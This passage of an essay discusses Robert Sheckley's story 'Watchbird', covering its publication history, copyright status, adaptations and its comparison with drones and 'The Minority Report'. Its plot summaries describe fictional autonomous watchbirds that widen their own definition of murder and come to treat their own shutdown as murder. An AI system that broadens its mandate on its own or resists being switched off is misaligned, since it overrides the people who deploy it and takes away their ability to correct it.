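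SFF Remembrance also complains that it is so hard to tell what Sheckley believes that his satire can read as nihilism. That is fair on some subjects. When a watchbird saves a prisoner from the electric chair, for example, Sheckley doesn't make clear whether he thinks the execution was wrong. He is clearer about responsibility. Gelsen tells the conference to use machines, "but not as judges and teachers and fathers", and he later blames the disaster on "giving a machine the job that was our own responsibility." Characters don't always speak for their authors, but Sheckley has a Hawk prove Gelsen right almost as soon as he finishes speaking.

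Sheckley doesn't make Gelsen a hero, though. Gelsen leaves the conference wondering whether he knew what he meant and whether there are any values he can hold on to, then hurries back to his plant to build the Hawks. By the time he has made up his mind, they are already in the air. He tells Macintyre that he doesn't hold him responsible: "It's me. It's everyone." The threat of a treason charge gives Gelsen a real excuse for building the Hawks, but a much poorer one for not asking Macintyre to include a restricting circuit.

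## Where to read the story, and its adaptations

"Watchbird" is free to read online or download in the United States from Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of ebooks. It was released there in August 2009 as ebook 29579, with Ed Emshwiller's illustrations. The story is wrongly labeled a novella in the automatically generated summary on its page. At about 7,200 words, it is a short story under the Hugo and Nebula award rules, which use that category for works under 7,500 words.

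Standard Ebooks, another volunteer project, released Sheckley's *Short Fiction* in October 2021. This free collection contains all his stories that are out of copyright in the United States, arranged in order of first publication. The editors worked from Project Gutenberg's transcriptions, so the two texts of "Watchbird" should be nearly identical.

Gregg Margarite recorded the whole story in 2010 for LibriVox, whose volunteers read public-domain books aloud. His reading lasts about 47 minutes, according to SFFaudio. Phil Chenevert made a second LibriVox recording of Sheckley's stories in 2012, adding "Warrior Race" and "Beside Still Waters".

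### Why it is free in the United States

The first copyright term for an American magazine story from 1953 was 28 years, after which the copyright expired unless someone had renewed it. Congress later made renewal automatic, but only for works from 1964 onwards. Either the magazine or Sheckley therefore had to renew the copyright on "Watchbird" by the end of 1981 to keep it in force.

It seems that neither of them filed a renewal. Project Gutenberg's transcribers report in a note at the end of the text that extensive research found no evidence of one. The Online Books Page's *Galaxy*, a list of the magazine's renewals, supports this. It lists renewals for February 1953 stories by Damon Knight, Algis Budrys and Theodore Sturgeon and for the last part of a Clifford Simak serial, but not for "Watchbird". The magazine renewed its September 1953 issue as a whole, but not the February one.

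Sheckley may have started renewing his copyrights too late to cover "Watchbird". DPWiki's *PGRule6/RobertSheckleyNotes*, a set of research notes for volunteer proofreaders, reproduces his renewal records. The earliest are dated 27 December 1982 and cover work from 1954, which he could renew for only four more days. The deadline for work from 1953 had passed almost a year earlier.

Sheckley later renewed the copyright on "The Leech" as it appeared in a 1955 anthology, but that renewal covers only his revisions for the book. If he also revised "Watchbird" for a later collection, the changes might have their own copyright, so the magazine text is the safer source for an adaptation.

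The story's copyright status is less certain outside the United States, and both free editions include a notice that readers should check their local law. Many countries never required copyright renewal and count the term from the author's death. Sheckley died in December 2005, so a term of life plus 70 years would run to the end of 2075. However, some of those countries end the term early for a foreign work whose copyright has expired in its home country.

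### Print editions

The table combines the listings at Author Wars, a bibliographic site, with those in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

| Year | Where "Watchbird" appeared | Publisher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1953 | *Galaxy Science Fiction*, February issue | *Galaxy* |
| 1953 | *Shadow of Tomorrow*, an anthology edited by Frederik Pohl | Permabooks |
| 1955 | *Untouched by Human Hands*, British edition | Michael Joseph |
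| 1960 | *Notions: Unlimited* | Bantam |
| 1967 | *Untouched by Human Hands*, British paperback | Four Square |
| 1979 | *The Status Civilization and Notions: Unlimited* | Ace |
| 1990 | *Watchbird*, a 35-page hardcover of this story alone | Pulphouse |
| 2012 | *Store of the Worlds*, edited by Alex Abramovich and Jonathan Lethem | New York Review Books |

Sheckley's first collection, *Untouched by Human Hands*, includes "Watchbird" only in its British edition, so SFF Remembrance's placement of the story in the book is wrong for the American one. Ballantine published the American edition in 1954 with thirteen stories. According to Author Wars' *Untouched by Human Hands*, Michael Joseph's British edition a year later replaced "The King's Wishes" and "The Demons" with "Watchbird" and "Hands Off". The first American Sheckley collection to include "Watchbird" was *Notions: Unlimited*.

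### The radio and audio plays

The first adaptation was a radio play, broadcast almost immediately in *Tales of Tomorrow*, a fifteen-episode series on the American network ABC that borrowed heavily from *Galaxy*. The reviewer in Tangent Online's *Watchbird — Robert Sheckley* believes the play opened the series on 1 January 1953. OTRR's *Tales of Tomorrow*, an episode log by old-time radio enthusiasts, lists "Made to Order" on that date and "Watch Bird" as the eighth episode, on 19 February. The log is probably right, since its compiler dates every episode and names the reference works used for the dates, while the reviewer gives no source.

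The play changes the premise. According to Tangent Online's reviewer, scientists at a private company learn to read minds well enough to tell when somebody is about to commit murder. The military, with Congress's approval, then puts the mind-reading device into flying watchbirds. Sheckley's watchbirds don't read thoughts, and the armed forces play no part in his story.

The reviewer also credits Sheckley with the term "electrical immobilizers" for the watchbirds' weapons and with the 2003 setting. Neither is in the magazine text, and both presumably come from the play. Sheckley gives no year, and his world of glowing radio tubes, IBM calculators and Sunday supplements looks much more like 1953.

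The play keeps the central idea that the machines' definition of violence grows "dangerously broad", according to *Tales of Tomorrow*, Old Time Retro Radio's notes to a restored recording.

Michael McCabe adapted the story in 1968 for *SF '68*, a Springbok Radio series made in Johannesburg, South Africa. OTRR's *SF 68* lists the episode among the surviving ones.

The 2000 audio drama was part of *2000X*, a series that the Hollywood Theater of the Ear produced for National Public Radio. William F. Nolan and Ytzhak Berle wrote the 35-minute script. The series' producer, Yuri Rasovsky, wanted stories set after 2000, according to OTR Plot Spot's *2000x*. "Watchbird" was easy to include because it has no stated year. Rasovsky hired the writer Harlan Ellison to help choose the stories and to host the series.

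The published descriptions of these three plays stop before the ending, and none mentions a Hawk. This is weak evidence that the scriptwriters cut the Hawk, because reviewers and publishers often leave out a twist. Recordings of all three plays exist, and the 1953 one runs 28 minutes.

### The television episode

The 2007 American anthology series *Masters of Science Fiction*, with introductions by the physicist Stephen Hawking, included an adaptation of "Watchbird". According to IMDb, Harold Becker directed the episode from a script by Sam Egan. Sean Astin plays Charlie Kramer, who designed the watchbirds, and James Cromwell plays his business partner, Randolph Ludwin.

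A DeBaser review of the Sheckley episode gives the fullest account of the plot. The watchbirds begin as weapons that look like falcons and help the United States win a war in the Middle East with few American losses. The President then wants them reprogrammed for security at home. Kramer has doubts, but Ludwin presses him to accept, and soon the machines are flying over 48 states with orders to use as little force as possible.

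To Kramer's surprise, this seems to work until an operation in Baltimore. The authorities have identified a group there as a terrorist cell and expect the watchbirds to attack it. The watchbirds find the group, detect no imminent danger and leave it alone. Officials then force Kramer to reprogram the watchbirds again, and the violence gets out of control.

The episode almost reverses Sheckley's plot. In the story, the watchbirds widen their definition of murder on their own, and the government tries to switch them off as soon as they go too far. In the episode, the watchbirds' restraint annoys the government, and people in power remove it. DeBaser's reviewer therefore blames the humans, not the drones. The episode is about political pressure on an engineer, and it is a weaker warning about learning machines because the watchbirds might have kept behaving well if nobody had tampered with them.

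Egan also swaps the two main roles. In the story, Gelsen doubts the machine and his engineer, Macintyre, reassures him. On television the engineer has the doubts and the businessman dismisses them. Kramer understands the watchbirds better than anyone, so he can't plead ignorance as Gelsen does. He also has a personal reason to want them to work, because as a boy he saw his mother murdered.

DeBaser's reviewer reveals only that one "ultimate and definitive choice" can end the violence. This differs from the story, in which the attempted solution produces a worse machine, the Hawk. The reviewer mentions no second machine, so Egan probably dropped it.

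According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Masters of Science Fiction*, ABC cancelled the series after four of its six episodes, and "Watchbird" first appeared on Canadian television later in 2007. A DVD followed in 2008, and the Science Channel broadcast the episode in the United States in 2012, under the series title *Stephen Hawking's Sci-Fi Masters*. The DeBaser and Tangent Online reviews describe the episode as unaired, which is true only of its original American run.

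SFFaudio's list of adaptations includes only one television version of "Watchbird", the *Masters of Science Fiction* episode. Tangent Online's reviewer says *The Twilight Zone* and *Babylon 5* also adapted the story. The reviewer may have included *Babylon 5* because Sheckley wrote a novel for that series, *A Call to Arms* (1999).

### "The Minority Report"

In its introduction to Sheckley's *Short Fiction*, Standard Ebooks correctly points out that "Watchbird" dealt with detecting murders in advance three years before Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report". Dick could easily have read "Watchbird", since *Galaxy* published one of his own stories four months later, but that doesn't show that he borrowed from it.

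The two stories have less in common than the comparison suggests. In Dick's, three mutants foresee murders well in advance, and the police lock people up before they have done anything. The plot depends on whether a man who learns of such a prediction can still choose to prove it wrong. Sheckley's watchbirds respond to what is about to happen rather than foreseeing it. When one of them stops Dinelli, he is already pointing a gun at the grocer, and an alert policeman would probably have stopped him too. The difficulty in Sheckley's story is telling whether the act about to happen is a murder.

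The stories are most alike in the early scene where the policemen wonder how anyone can be guilty of a crime that a machine has prevented. Sheckley drops this problem after a few lines, while Dick builds a system of justice on it. The stories become a little more alike later in "Watchbird", when Sheckley describes the machines as lightning that "anticipated your moves and punished your intentions."

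### Armed drones

In 2013 a reader sent the story to the website Boing Boing, which posted it under the title *Robert Sheckley nailed the problem with drones in 1953*, with Gelsen's objection as the main quotation. Several commenters replied that the comparison didn't hold, because the drones then in the news were remote-controlled aircraft and a person decided when to fire. One commenter argued that people should complain about the policy of bombing distant countries and stop blaming the weapon.

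They were right about the drones of 2013, which had pilots watching screens, while the watchbirds and the Hawks have no pilots. The story is a much better fit for weapons that choose their own targets, and another commenter pointed out that the United States was already spending heavily on autonomous aircraft.

Some of the story applies even when a person fires the weapon. One commenter compared the watchbirds' growing list of what counts as murder to "mission creep", joking that no human bureaucracy would do that. The people running an air campaign can widen their definition of who counts as a threat without any learning circuits. The same commenter thought the arguments against killing without trial were stronger in the radio play than in the magazine story. This is plausible, since the play brings in the military.

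Jesse Willis at SFFaudio also compares the watchbirds to a drone, the missile-carrying Reaper, but he thinks the story is about the difference between a killing and a murder, not the technology. His reading fits the text better than Boing Boing's headline, because Sheckley spends very little time on how the watchbirds fly or shoot and a great deal on what they count as murder.

Another of Boing Boing's commenters complained that the watchbirds have no off switch. Engineers can switch them off, but only at the factory and one at a time, and the first shutdowns lead the remaining watchbirds to treat switching one off as murder.
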